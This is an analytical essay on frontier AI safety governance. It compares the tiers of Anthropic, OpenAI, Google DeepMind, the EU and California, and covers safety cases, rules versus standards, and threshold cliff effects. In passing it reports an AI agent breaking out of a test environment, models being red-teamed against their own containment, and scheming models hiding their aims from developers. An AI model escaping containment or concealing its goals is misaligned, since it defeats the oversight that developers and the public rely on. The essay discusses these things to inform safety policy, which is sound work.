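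### Tests that take longer than the models last

The speed of AI progress also limits how much a better test can help. If a test has an error of ±w points and models improve by g points a month, a developer's newest model will be in the uncertain band around a threshold for about 2w ÷ g months. With an error of ±5 points and an improvement of 2 points a month, that is five months. A study that takes longer will finish after the developer's newer models have left the band.

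The laboratory trial began on 26 June 2025, and Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, nearly eight months later. A team of four had already spent much of their time preparing it, which took more than a year of work in all. Four new frontier models came out while participants were in the laboratory. Anthropic, which supported the trial, cites this delay as a main reason the results left its question open.

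OpenAI's cyber designations went from High to Critical in less time than that, just under seven months. If its caution over GPT-5.3-Codex was unnecessary, the real interval was even shorter. Biological capabilities may not advance at the same pace, but a trial that began when a model reached one tier could easily end after another model had reached the next.

METR proposes a separate series of trials, about two a year, each testing several models together. Companies would still use quick tests for every release, and the trials would show how far to trust those tests. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, which is within the range METR gives for the cost of leading biology question sets. Most of that cost does not depend on how many models the participants use. METR considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

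This would work only where a company can reverse its decision. If a trial shows that a model behind an online service needs stronger filters, the company can add them, and a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable. But nobody can recall a model's weights once a company has published them. METR also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, and to think in advance about which results should trigger them.

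### Why cybersecurity tests do better

The case that tests can distinguish tiers is strongest in cybersecurity, where a test can closely resemble the real task. Testers can safely attack a copy of software that people use and check whether the attack worked. They do not have to recruit novices or wait for cells to grow, as some biology tests require.

A well-designed test can also show how much help a model needs. In July 2025, OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent on cyber range scenarios, one of which required moving through an imitation online shop's network and stealing data from its cloud storage. OpenAI ran this scenario in three ways, giving models only the goal, a rough plan, or part of the solution. No model succeeded with only the goal or the plan, but ChatGPT agent and two other models succeeded reliably with the partial solution. Such a test can distinguish a model that can finish an attack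 someone else has largely worked out from one that can run an attack alone, which is the kind of distinction that tiers need.

Such tests can produce an answer quickly. In Astra's case, OpenAI took less than four weeks to go from being unable to rule out Critical capability to confirming it. The model had produced working attacks on real software, so nobody had to argue about whether a question set resembled the real task.

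Even good tests cannot fix a boundary that is unclearly worded. OpenAI's earlier post gave, as one example of its High level, a model that can develop working remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, which is close to its wording for Critical. A model that broke into two such systems with occasional guidance would be High, and one that broke into twenty alone would be Critical. To classify a model between these, OpenAI would have to decide how many systems count as "many".

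The highest biology tiers have no equivalent test. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold and part of OpenAI's Critical level concern experts who design new threats, while the laboratory trial studied novices who followed established methods. METR expects trials with experts to be substantially harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, researchers would have to define success at something nobody has done, and the work would need closer oversight because its results could be dangerous. No one appears to have published a laboratory trial with such experts, or a repeat of the novice trial with 2026 models.

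## Fixed safeguards or a case-by-case argument

Once a model has been placed in a tier, or is being treated as if it were in one as a precaution, the developer needs to know what it must do. Rule-writers can list the safeguards before any model has the relevant capability, or they can wait and require the developer to argue that a particular model is safe enough. Legal theorists have long studied this as the choice between rules and standards.

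### Rules and standards

A speed limit is a rule, because drivers know before they set out what the law allows. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because nobody knows exactly what it allows until a court judges a particular journey. (Confusingly, a safeguard standard such as ASL-3 is closer to a rule in this sense, since it sets out protections in advance.)

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares the two by cost. Rules usually cost more to write, because somebody has to work out the right answer beforehand. Standards usually cost more to apply, because the person deciding how to act has to work out the answer, and so does the court that judges the act later. The choice therefore depends on how often the same kind of case comes up. If W is the extra cost of writing the rule, and S is the amount it saves each time somebody applies it, the rule is cheaper over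 n cases when

n × S > W.

Suppose a detailed list of safeguards costs $12 million more to write than a one-line duty to keep risk acceptable. Checking a model against the list costs $1 million, while preparing and reviewing a full safety argument under the duty costs $3 million. The list saves $2 million per model, so it is cheaper overall from the seventh model onwards. But if the threat changes so much that the list has to be replaced after four models, it will have saved only $8 million, less than the extra cost of writing it.

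Some dangers from frontier AI recur often enough to justify a fixed rule. The question of how much a model helps novices with biological weapons arose with both Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, and it arises again with every new frontier model. OpenAI released two models at its Critical cyber level within eight weeks. But no company appears to have announced a model that can design a new pathogen or fully automate AI research, so anyone writing safeguards for those capabilities has no earlier case to learn from. On cost alone, Kaplow's theory favours fixed safeguards for dangers that many models already pose and case-by-case arguments for new dangers.

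Kaplow also separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed the law is, so a rule can be simple and a standard can be detailed. Anthropic published its ASL-3 deployment goal in advance, but the goal works like a standard because the company still had to judge whether each model met it. California's threshold of 10^26 operations is almost a pure rule.

The analogy with law breaks down because a court applies a legal standard, while under the company frameworks the developer judges its own argument. This makes the argument much easier to apply but gives outsiders less reason to trust the result.

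### The case for fixed safeguards

Kaplow argues that people are more likely to obey a law when they can cheaply find out what it requires before they act. This matters most for protections that take a long time to build. According to Williams and Freund, Karnofsky stressed how much effort Anthropic needed to develop and implement the ASL-3 protections, even though its policy described them. OpenAI wrote a standard for Astra in 25 days, but no company could make its data centres resistant to state attackers in that time.

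An auditor with no knowledge of biology can also check much of a fixed list of safeguards. If the list requires two people to approve any access to the model's weights, the auditor can read the access logs and ask one employee to try to get access alone. To check an argument that malicious users cannot get dangerous help from the model, the auditor would have to understand the biology, know the current jailbreaks, and judge whether the company's testers were as capable as real attackers.

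A fixed list also makes it easier to hold the company accountable, because a court or a journalist can see that an item is missing without an expert's help. A company rushing to launch can rewrite an argument in a week, but it may need months to install a missing control.

These advantages depend on the list being right. A company can meet every requirement and still leave a serious danger unaddressed, and if the requirements are expensive enough, it has a reason to deny that its model has reached the tier.

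### The case for arguments

Most of Anthropic's ASL-3 measures deal with people who misuse a model or steal its weights. A company could have met them all and still had an agent break out of a test environment, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. OpenAI has since concluded that it should train frontier models with no live internet access, and it now has teams of its strongest models attack its containment system to look for ways out. Few people would have put that on a list of safeguards in 2023. A general duty to show that the risk is acceptable would have covered the danger without amendment, but only if somebody at the company had thought of it. The developer can do that thinking later than someone writing a fixed list, when the model is available to study.

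An argument can also count safeguards together. Suppose a filter stops 90% of dangerous requests, monitoring catches 80% of those that get through, and account checks stop half of the rest. If the layers fail independently, the share that succeeds is

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1%.

All three layers would fail a checklist that required each to stop 95%, although together they stop 99%. But if everyone skilled enough to beat the filter can also evade the monitoring, the monitoring adds nothing and 5% succeed. A good argument has to address this possibility, which separate pass marks would not reveal. OpenAI now assesses whether its combined protections are sufficient at each stage, from research to public release.

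Buhl and colleagues add that a safety case has to justify the company's framework as well as show that the company followed it. A developer that argues its model is safe because it falls below every capability threshold must also explain why a model just below those thresholds would be safe. Setting out this reasoning makes gaps easier for reviewers to find. According to *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a post that collects views for and against safety cases, Teixeira and colleagues also expect them to give basic researchers, applied scientists and policymakers something to work on together.

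The form of the argument can change as models improve. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four categories of argument, starting with a system's total inability to cause a catastrophe, followed by control measures strong enough to prevent one. A developer whose model gains a dangerous ability can switch categories under the same duty, whereas a fixed list of safeguards would need a new tier.

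### Objections to arguments

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, worries that safety cases encourage motivated reasoning. In a comment quoted in the same post, he says that asking researchers to write one would harm their thinking, because they would be arguing that a model is safe. He would rather they simply gathered evidence.

Feakins and colleagues reply that preparing a proper safety case does involve gathering evidence about risk from the start of development. They think Greenblatt has repeated, knowingly or not, safety engineers' old complaint about cases that exist only to confirm a decision. This is a fair defence of the method, but it does not show that a company about to launch a product will use it properly.

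One possible remedy is a "risk case", in which somebody argues that the system is dangerous. Clymer and colleagues suggested reviewing one alongside the safety case, and the International AI Safety Report has cited the suggestion. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical. They point out that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the people who devised them meant them to replace safety cases. That history counts against relying on risk cases alone, but it is weaker evidence against using one to check a company that would otherwise hear only its own arguments.

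Buhl and colleagues would rely on independent review, but they name a lack of reviewing capacity as one of three main obstacles. Anthropic gives a similar reason for requiring so little outside review of its Risk Reports, saying that no well-established organisations exist to do it. Williams and Freund answer that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to use them.

Reviewing safety cases may not take many people. Suppose ten developers each have four models a year that need a safety case, and each review takes five specialists two months. That comes to 400 person-months a year, or about 33 full-time reviewers. They would be hard to recruit, because they would need rare skills and would have to be independent of the companies that most want to hire people with those skills.

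There is also no agreement on how strong an argument must be. In other industries, according to Feakins and colleagues, regulators, users and developers decide how much residual risk to tolerate, and a named risk owner then accepts it or spends more on reducing it. British safety regulation requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the owner must keep reducing it until further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Suppose better monitoring costs $10 million a year and halves a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an attack that would kill 1,000 people. It would save half a life a year on average, at $20 million per life, and the owner would have to defend the decision to buy it or not. For frontier AI, nobody can estimate the probability of such an attack with any confidence, and if the possible harm is human extinction, even a tiny probability could justify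 almost any cost.

Carmakers have an international standard, ISO 26262, that settles some of what a case-by-case argument would otherwise have to establish. They assess the risk from a fault, and that risk determines the safety integrity level they must reach. Feakins and colleagues see the AI companies' tiers as roughly equivalent to these levels, but without industry standards to support them. They would like researchers to develop such standards, though engineers have long had reservations about integrity levels.

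They object, however, to Clymer and colleagues' idea of turning safety arguments into hard standards, because safety cases are supposed to change with the system. Kaplow's reasoning supports Clymer and colleagues where cases recur, since starting again each time is wasteful after several developers have made the same argument about the same kind of model. GPT-6.1 Terra illustrates both the benefit and the danger of reuse, because it reused Astra's protections but its price also made attacks cheaper.

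In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (2025), Greenblatt doubts that companies can make these arguments at all for AI that outperforms top human experts. A strong case would have to show that the most capable states could not steal the system. He thinks no company is likely to manage that if it is needed within four years, especially without crippling its own productivity. The case would also have to rule out scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its developer, and he expects known methods to provide too little evidence. He thinks a less demanding safety case would have only a little influence on companies, particularly the less responsible ones.

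If he is right, choosing case-by-case arguments over fixed safeguards does not avoid the problem that led Anthropic to drop its higher tiers. A company that cannot build protection against states cannot honestly claim to have it. It could argue that the protection is unnecessary, and a weak reviewer might agree.

Deliberate attack makes all of this harder than it is for aircraft. Hazards such as metal fatigue involve no adversary, but hackers look for gaps in a safety argument, and a misaligned model might too. An argument that was sound at launch can fail once somebody finds a new jailbreak. Feakins and colleagues note that engineers have traditionally kept safety cases separate from security cases, which deal with attackers. Google makes some allowance for new attacks by providing for updates to a safety case after incidents and sending material changes back to its internal reviewers.

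### One model under six designs

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. The model passes every quick biology test, so those tests can no longer show that it is safe. It has broken out of one well-defended browser without human help. OpenAI's Critical definition requires success against many well-defended systems, and testers have not tried the model on enough of them to know whether it meets that definition. The developer has signed the EU's code, does business in California, and follows each company's framework in turn.

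The legal thresholds are easy to apply. The model's compute is thirty times the EU's threshold and three times California's, and the developer's revenue is four times California's revenue threshold. Both laws would cover the developer even if it had overestimated its compute by a factor of two. In the EU, the developer could in theory argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but the broken browser makes that argument hopeless.

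The developer then faces a penalty of up to $60 million under the EU law, but at most $1 million per violation (0.05% of its revenue) under the California law.

Under Anthropic's policy before February 2026, the biology results would have been enough to require ASL-3 safeguards, because the developer could not make a convincing case that the model was below the threshold. The developer would also have had to show that the model was below the next threshold, CBRN-4, and the quick tests would not have helped. If it could not show this, it would have needed ASL-4 safeguards, which Anthropic had never defined.

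The model's hacking skill, probably its more urgent danger, would not have triggered any fixed safeguards. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had listed cyber operations only as a capability under "active assessment", and that version 3 removed even that. Under the rules in place since February, the developer would keep its ASL-3 protections for biology and explain the remaining risk in a Risk Report. Anthropic covers cyberattacks in its separate compliance framework, so a developer that copied both documents would still have a cyber tier that California could enforce.

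OpenAI's framework applies most directly to the hacking. The model is at least High, so the developer needs safeguards before releasing it or using it widely inside the company. If the developer expects the model to reach Critical, it also needs safeguards during development. If it decides that the model is already at Critical, it must halt development until it has specified new safeguards. One more successful break-in could therefore stop development, but the framework leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer.

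The same break-in would probably matter less under Google's framework. Google measures a model's contribution to harm against a world without generative AI, so this model has probably reached the cyber Critical Capability Level already, regardless of what other companies' models can do. The developer would then have to make a safety case before public release, and could argue in it that rivals' models already offer similar help. Google considers ordinary controls such as background checks enough to prevent its own staff from misusing such a model, and requires no review before they use it.

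The biology results are harder to classify. The developer must assess residual risk if it calls the possible harm "significant", and must include a safety case with the assessment if it calls the harm "severe".

| Design | What the threshold settles | What remains open to argument | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer must notify the Commission, write risk tiers, and assess and reduce systemic risk | Whether the tiers are appropriate and the remaining risk is acceptable | The developer, then the Commission through its AI Office |
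| California SB 53 | The developer must publish and follow a safety framework | Nearly everything in the framework, including which capabilities count as dangerous | The developer; a court if the Attorney General sues |
| Anthropic before February 2026 | ASL-3 safeguards for biology, none for hacking | Whether the model is below CBRN-4, and whether the safeguards achieve ASL-3's goals | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
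| Anthropic since February 2026 | Continued ASL-3 protections for biology | Whether the remaining risk is justified, in a Risk Report | The same two people; sometimes the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust as well |
| OpenAI | Safeguards before release, and during development if the model is likely to reach Critical | Which safeguards to use, and whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk | The company's leadership, advised by an internal group and overseen by a board committee |
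| Google DeepMind | An assessment of residual risk, and a safety case at a Critical Capability Level | Which safeguards to use, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable | An internal governance body |

### Thresholds that call for an argument

All six designs use thresholds to determine who has to act, or when, and rely on case-by-case argument to judge whether the model is safe enough. Only Anthropic's old policy also fixed a substantial set of safeguards, and only for one of this model's two dangers. The usual contrast between fixed rules and flexible arguments therefore overstates how much the designs differ in practice.

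They differ more in who judges the argument. Only the EU lets an official reject the developer's conclusion and restrict the model. In the other five, the developer decides first and may never have to convince anyone else. OpenAI acknowledges in a policy statement that frontier laboratories still largely set their own rules for managing these risks. Outsiders may not know who in the company made the decision. Google's current framework, for example, does not name the body that reviews a safety case. An earlier version, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of the 2025 policies, named three internal councils as possible reviewers of a response plan.

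Google's framework is the clearest example of using tiers to decide when a developer must argue that a model is safe, because it requires a safety case only at its upper tier. OpenAI's levels work similarly, but the company has also begun to require a safety review before any model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. Anthropic now publishes its Risk Reports on a schedule, so it explains a model's risk without waiting for the model to cross a threshold.

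Using a ladder this way makes sense on Kaplow's reasoning. Ordinary models are numerous and similar, so a rule that is easy to apply can deal with them, and the few skilled reviewers can spend their time on the unusual ones. But the rule relies on tests, which can be inconclusive. The invented model's biology scores, for example, don't establish whether it is above or below a level. If the developer has to write a safety case only when tests show that the model has reached the level, it could release the model without one because its evidence is poor.

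A developer can avoid this by writing a safety case whenever it cannot rule out that a model has reached the level. Google already words its stealth level this way, though it asks only for a risk assessment there. Anthropic's old policy applied the same presumption to safeguards. Applying it to safety cases would give reviewers more of them to assess, but it would require them where the tests are least informative.

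## Cliff effects at a threshold

Replacing a fixed list of safeguards with a safety case written for each model does not remove the cliff effect at a threshold, because a developer's duties still jump when its model reaches that level. Legal scholars call laws with such jumps "bumpy". Eisenberg's *Discontinuities in Criminal Law* describes how a tiny difference in harm or blame can lead to a drastically different punishment under a bumpy law, but only a slightly higher one under a "smooth" law. Kolber's *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (2016) treats bumpiness as separate from the choice between rules and standards. For example, a speeding fine that rises with every mile per hour over the limit is a smooth rule, while a ban on reckless driving with a fixed prison term is a bumpy standard, because a driver who only just breaks it gets the whole term.

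### Cost, protection and public meaning

Crossing a threshold can sharply increase a developer's compliance burden, because a whole set of new duties applies at once. The size of the increase varies greatly. A low-revenue company that crosses California's compute threshold has to publish a short report on its model and report serious incidents. Under Anthropic's old policy, a model that reached the CBRN-4 threshold would have needed security against state attackers, which the company did not know how to provide.

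A single threshold also creates a cliff in protection, because a model just below it gets few safeguards or none. Suppose a model at the threshold, without safeguards, has a 4 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and the required safeguards remove 90% of that risk. The risk is then 0.4 in 1,000 just above the threshold and almost 4 in 1,000 just below it, so the slightly weaker model is about ten times as dangerous in use. If four tiers together provided the same protection, each removing about 44% of the remaining risk, a model just below any tier's threshold would be less than twice as dangerous as one just above it.

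European policymakers have already worried about strong models that fall below their compute threshold of 10^25 operations. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported in 2025 that the sudden success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had led them to consider changing the threshold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, lists 33 models that it estimates reached 10^25 operations, and none is from DeepSeek.

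The last cliff effect is in public reaction. When a company declares that its model has crossed a threshold, journalists, regulators and customers ask questions that they don't ask about a model slightly below it. This effect is small for the EU's systemic-risk class, which dozens of models have entered, but it was much larger for the first model at OpenAI's Critical level.

Anthropic had hoped to make use of this cliff effect. It says it planned to take evidence that a model had crossed an important threshold to governments and other companies and argue that they should act too. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the company's policy, now thinks the plan relied on a mistaken picture. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he writes that no single "risk line" would come early enough to prevent significant risk and late enough for a public campaign to succeed. He fears that a company that slowed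 down on ambiguous evidence would mostly seem to be "crying wolf".

### One step of 100 or four steps of 25

The size of a regulatory step can affect whether a developer crosses it. Suppose a single threshold imposes duties that cost 100, while a tiered system spreads the same duties over four tiers at 25 each. The developer's next gain in capability is worth 60. Crossing the single threshold would leave the developer 40 worse off, so it stops just below. Under the tiered system, crossing one tier leaves it 35 better off, so it continues and adds the first set of safeguards.

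If the gain takes the model through several tiers at once, the advantage shrinks. The developer would still come out 10 ahead after crossing two tiers, but it would lose 15 by crossing three. If it crossed all four, it would again face a cost of 100 and stop. In general, a gain worth v is worth making on a ladder of n equal steps with a total cost of B only if

v > k × B ÷ n,

where k is the number of tiers the model crosses. Fast progress raises k. If tiers are 20 points apart, models improve by 2 points a month and a company releases one every five months, each release covers half a tier. Progress would have to be eight times as fast for a single release to cross four.

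The example assumes that the larger jump is worth no more than the smaller one. If each additional tier brought in 60, a four-tier jump would be worth 240 and the developer would cross under either design. The example also assumes that the developer considers only its next model. Most safeguards are expensive to build but fairly cheap to reuse, as OpenAI found when it put Astra's protections on GPT-6.1 Terra. A company that expects to release five models above the line, each worth 60, would pay 100 to earn 300. The single step is therefore most likely to stop a small developer with one promising model, and much less likely to stop a leading company.

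If a developer stops short of a dangerous capability because it can't afford the safeguards, the rule has worked. The problem is when the developer keeps the capability and changes only how it is measured, for example by choosing tests that are less likely to detect it or by interpreting the threshold narrowly.

A developer can dispute four boundaries under a ladder, instead of one under a single threshold. If the tests and arguments at each boundary cost 10, and other costs are 100 under either system, the total is 140 for the ladder and 110 for the single threshold.

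### The incentive not to declare a crossing

The best evidence that developers feel this pressure comes from inside Anthropic. Karnofsky writes that the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching, within two years, capabilities that would probably cross the CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 threshold. He saw no plausible way to build the expected protections in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or releasing models only in very limited settings. Staff knew that declaring a threshold crossed could be "extremely damaging to the company" and thought it would do the public little good. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked these capabilities and that safeguards were on track to be strong enough.

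He adds that he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, so his account is evidence of pressure but not of a false finding. He was also defending a change he had spent about a year arguing for. Still, he was admitting something unflattering about his own employer that outsiders could hardly have discovered. Anthropic's official announcement does not mention the pressure.

Williams and Freund agree that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold. They find a related problem in the clause that let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival at the same threshold had weaker ones. If Anthropic had wanted to use that clause, it would have had a reason to argue that its own model added little risk, even if the model added a lot.

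Disagreement within a company about what a step requires can also make the step easier to meet. Karnofsky recalls that some colleagues thought ASL-3 security should stop even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard did not cover such employees. He believes Anthropic probably met the easier version even without its limits on how fast data can leave its systems, one of the main measures it adopted.

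OpenAI's decision to place Astra at Critical is the strongest evidence on the other side. The company declared the crossing itself and accepted some delay, which disproves the claim that no company will ever declare a crossing to its own disadvantage. But OpenAI had much more control over the consequences than Anthropic's staff thought they had, because OpenAI wrote the Critical standard and judged whether it had met that standard.

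The evidence was also harder to deny, because Astra had produced working attacks on real software, while Anthropic's biology tests were inconclusive. OpenAI was already under scrutiny after the Hugging Face break-in, and would have been in serious trouble if people had later learned that it had hidden such a capability. The label may even have helped it sell the model to security teams. The two cases suggest that a company will declare a crossing when the evidence is clear and the consequences are bearable, and is under the most pressure to deny one that is poorly proven and would be ruinous to admit, though two companies are too few to establish this.

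### Models just under the compute lines

The legal thresholds similarly tempt developers to stay below them. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, use "avoision" for conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. They expect developers to have reasons to stay below the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, but found little documentation of firms avoiding the Act in this way. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, warn that developers could use compute-saving techniques to stay below the threshold without making their models any safer.

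There appear to be no data showing that developers train models just under a legal compute line. The closest source, Epoch AI's list, is inconclusive. Six of its 33 models have an estimated training compute between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU's line. But the newest models on the list date from spring 2025, before the EU's duties applied, so their developers had little reason yet to stay below the line.

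The estimates are also too rough to reveal a cluster. Where developers publish too little information, Epoch AI often infers compute from benchmark scores, and those inferences are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model estimated at 8 × 10^24 operations could easily have used anything from 3.6 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25. Epoch AI lists another 22 models that are probably below the threshold but might be above it. By contrast, *Suspicious discontinuities*, a blog post about patterns of this kind, shows spikes at round numbers such as 95% in results from Russian polling stations. Those spikes are easy to see because there are many polling stations and each reports an exact figure.

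Leading developers probably have little reason to stay below 10^25 operations. Yew and colleagues cite estimates of up to €400,000 for bringing some AI systems and models into compliance with the Act. Anthropic's chief executive has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch AI puts at 3.6 × 10^25 operations, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The systemic-risk duties may well cost more than €400,000, but they would have to cost far more before a company at the frontier gave up capability to avoid them. Smaller companies, which will reach the threshold as computing gets cheaper, should be more tempted to stay below it.

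More models will soon be available to study. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. A separate projection by Epoch AI puts about 30 models above the American threshold of 10^26 by the start of 2027. Researchers would still need developers to publish their compute figures.

### Ways to soften a step

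Rule-writers can reduce the jump in requirements at a threshold by adding a lower tier, as Google did with its Tracked Capability Levels. A model at one of these levels needs a risk assessment, so the developer has done some of the work before it has to produce a safety case. But the extra tier also adds a boundary that people can dispute. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the unexplained boundary between "significant" and "severe" harm.

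*Brackets are a bad way to regulate*, a forum post, argues that extra tiers solve only part of the problem. It cites US cocaine trafficking law, which sets no mandatory minimum sentence below 500 grams, a five-year minimum from 500 grams, and a ten-year minimum from 5 kilograms. One more gram can therefore raise the minimum by five years, even though the next four kilograms leave it unchanged. More brackets would reduce the jumps but make the law long and hard to follow, so the post recommends a continuous formula.

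A continuous duty for AI might require one hour of outside testing for every 10^23 operations used in training. A developer would need 100 hours at the EU's threshold and 1,000 at the American one, and would have no special reason to stop at any particular point on the scale. The maximum EU fine already works this way for large companies, because it rises with turnover. Kolber (2020) argues in *Line Drawing in the Dark* that smoothing the law also limits the damage from a misplaced line. If testers overestimate a model's training compute by 5%, its developer would have to arrange 5% more testing instead of taking on a whole new set of duties.

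But many duties can't grow gradually. A company either releases a model or doesn't, and it requires either one person or two to approve access to the weights. A formula also gives every developer a small reason to under-report, so inspectors would have to check every figure carefully, not only those near a threshold.

A safety margin moves the threshold to a lower level of risk without changing the burden of crossing it. In the earlier example, if the developer has to act when the risk without safeguards is 1 in 1,000 instead of 4 in 1,000, the most dangerous unprotected model is only a quarter as risky. However, the developer has to add safeguards sooner, and more users with harmless questions encounter its filters.

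A company can go further by applying safeguards when it can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. It then doesn't have to admit that a crossing has happened, so the public significance of its decision changes less abruptly. But the public warning is also weaker, as Anthropic found with ASL-3. Karnofsky is also unsure whether such strong protection against a few kinds of misuse was worth the effort. Companies also still have an incentive to deny a crossing. Admitting that they can't rule one out now triggers the safeguards, so a company under pressure may claim too quickly that it can.

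Lawmakers can also phase duties in. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the EU waited a year, until August 2026, before enforcing its rules on developers of new general-purpose models. Companies had time to prepare, but during that year the Commission could not punish them for ignoring the rules. A year is also long enough for a developer's models to move up a tier, as OpenAI's did in cybersecurity.

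Deadlines can also slip. Days before the Commission's powers began, the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The change did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. A delay is harder to justify for a capability tier because the model already has the dangerous ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed interim measures when the required safeguards were not ready. This shortens the gap, but somebody still has to judge whether the interim measures are good enough.

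### The case for a sharp line

Sharp lines are common in other areas of law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls thresholds a standard way of deciding who has to comply, and gives the example of the US Fair Labor Standards Act, which exempts businesses with under $500,000 in yearly revenue from keeping certain records. A business with $499,000 is exempt from a duty that one with $501,000 has, but few people object, because the duty is modest and the line is clear.

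A single threshold takes little work to enforce. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before its powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If Kumar and Manning are right, there will be roughly three to nine models above the threshold for each staff member by the end of 2028. The unit could not also study every model below the threshold to decide how much to require of each developer.

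With a compute threshold, a company also knows when to prepare. *Training Compute Thresholds* proposes that developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to a training run, before it starts. A company could then hire testers and improve its security while the model is training, which is harder if its duties depend on the finished model's capabilities.

A large, definite step can also prompt a big organisation to act. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to jailbreak without something like the old policy. The work involved many teams with other priorities, who had to put classifiers into production, keep them cheap to run, deal with customer complaints and check that partners used the same protections. A public requirement gave all of them the same goal. But the effect depended on the goal being achievable. With ASL-4, he felt the company could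 only try measures that were unlikely to work, or make small improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon. This supports steps that are demanding but not ruinous, so it favours a sharp threshold at ASL-3 more than at ASL-4.

A numerical threshold leaves less room for bargaining over a particular model than a word like "severe" does, because a developer can't easily dispute that 3 × 10^25 is more than 10^25. The EU does, however, let a developer argue that its model poses no systemic risk. Governments can also bargain over the number. France and Germany pushed to raise it to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported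 a revision, but that the Commission had not committed to one by April.

*Training Compute Thresholds* recommends using a compute threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but the threshold soon catches many more if regulators don't raise it. Frequent changes, however, would take away some of the predictability that makes a sharp threshold attractive. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026), a computer simulation in which companies choose how close to a threshold to operate, includes this "rule churn" in the regulator's losses. Large increases also leave out many models. Epoch AI gives compute figures for 25 of the 33 models on its list, and raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 would have left only two of those 25 above it.

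## Whether tiers claim more precision than the evidence has

Adding tiers makes each step smaller, but every extra tier is another claim about the model. A tier rests on a written description, some test scores and a committee's judgement, so developers usually don't know how much more dangerous a level 4 model is than a level 3 model, or whether level 4 in biology is about as dangerous as level 4 in hacking. Numbered levels look like measurements, so people will probably assume that the developer knows how much the danger increases between levels. They may also assume that the same level means about the same danger in both fields.

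The companies' own labels give this criticism some support. In May 2025, Anthropic required different protections at its two thresholds numbered 4, and Google recommends security levels from 2+ to 4 for capability levels that are all numbered 1. At both companies, the numbers rank thresholds within one kind of danger but can't be used to compare thresholds for different kinds.

An ordinal scale gives only the order of things. Finishing places in a marathon are ordinal, since the runner in second place may be a second or an hour behind the winner. AI tiers are ordinal at best. Engineers have used ordinal grades for decades, and their experience shows when such grades are useful and when they mislead.

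### Grades with a failure rate

Safety integrity levels (SILs) are the grades closest to a measurement. They come from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as the emergency shutdown in a chemical plant. Each SIL sets a target for how rarely a safety function may fail dangerously, and each target is ten times as strict as the one below. Feakins and colleagues compared the AI companies' tiers to levels of this kind.

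| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour of continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
| SIL 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| SIL 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| SIL 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |

Suppose the pressure in a tank becomes dangerous once every ten years, and the owner will tolerate one explosion in 5,000 years. The shutdown system must cut the risk by a factor of 500, so it may fail at most once in 500 emergencies. That puts it in SIL 2, which covers reductions of more than 100 and up to 1,000 times, according to *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), a set of slides from an association of the standard's users.

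The figures work well for parts that wear out, because engineers can count how often a valve sticks, but badly for software, which fails only because of mistakes in its design. To show with 95% confidence that a program fails dangerously less than once in 10^8 hours, testers would have to run it for about 3 × 10^8 hours, or roughly 34,000 years, without a failure. Yet according to a presentation by IEC (2022), the body that publishes the standard, the importance of design mistakes in complex systems drove the whole concept of the levels.

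In practice, the level determines how carefully engineers must develop the software. The safety consultant Redmill, in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, warns that people who were asked for a SIL 3 system and followed the SIL 3 process conclude that they have built one. Following the process gives some grounds for confidence, but it does not establish the failure rate. He also found that standards derive their levels differently, so "level 3" means little unless the speaker names the standard. IEC 61508 starts from the risk reduction a system needs, while a guideline for carmakers starts from how hard the car would be to control after a failure.

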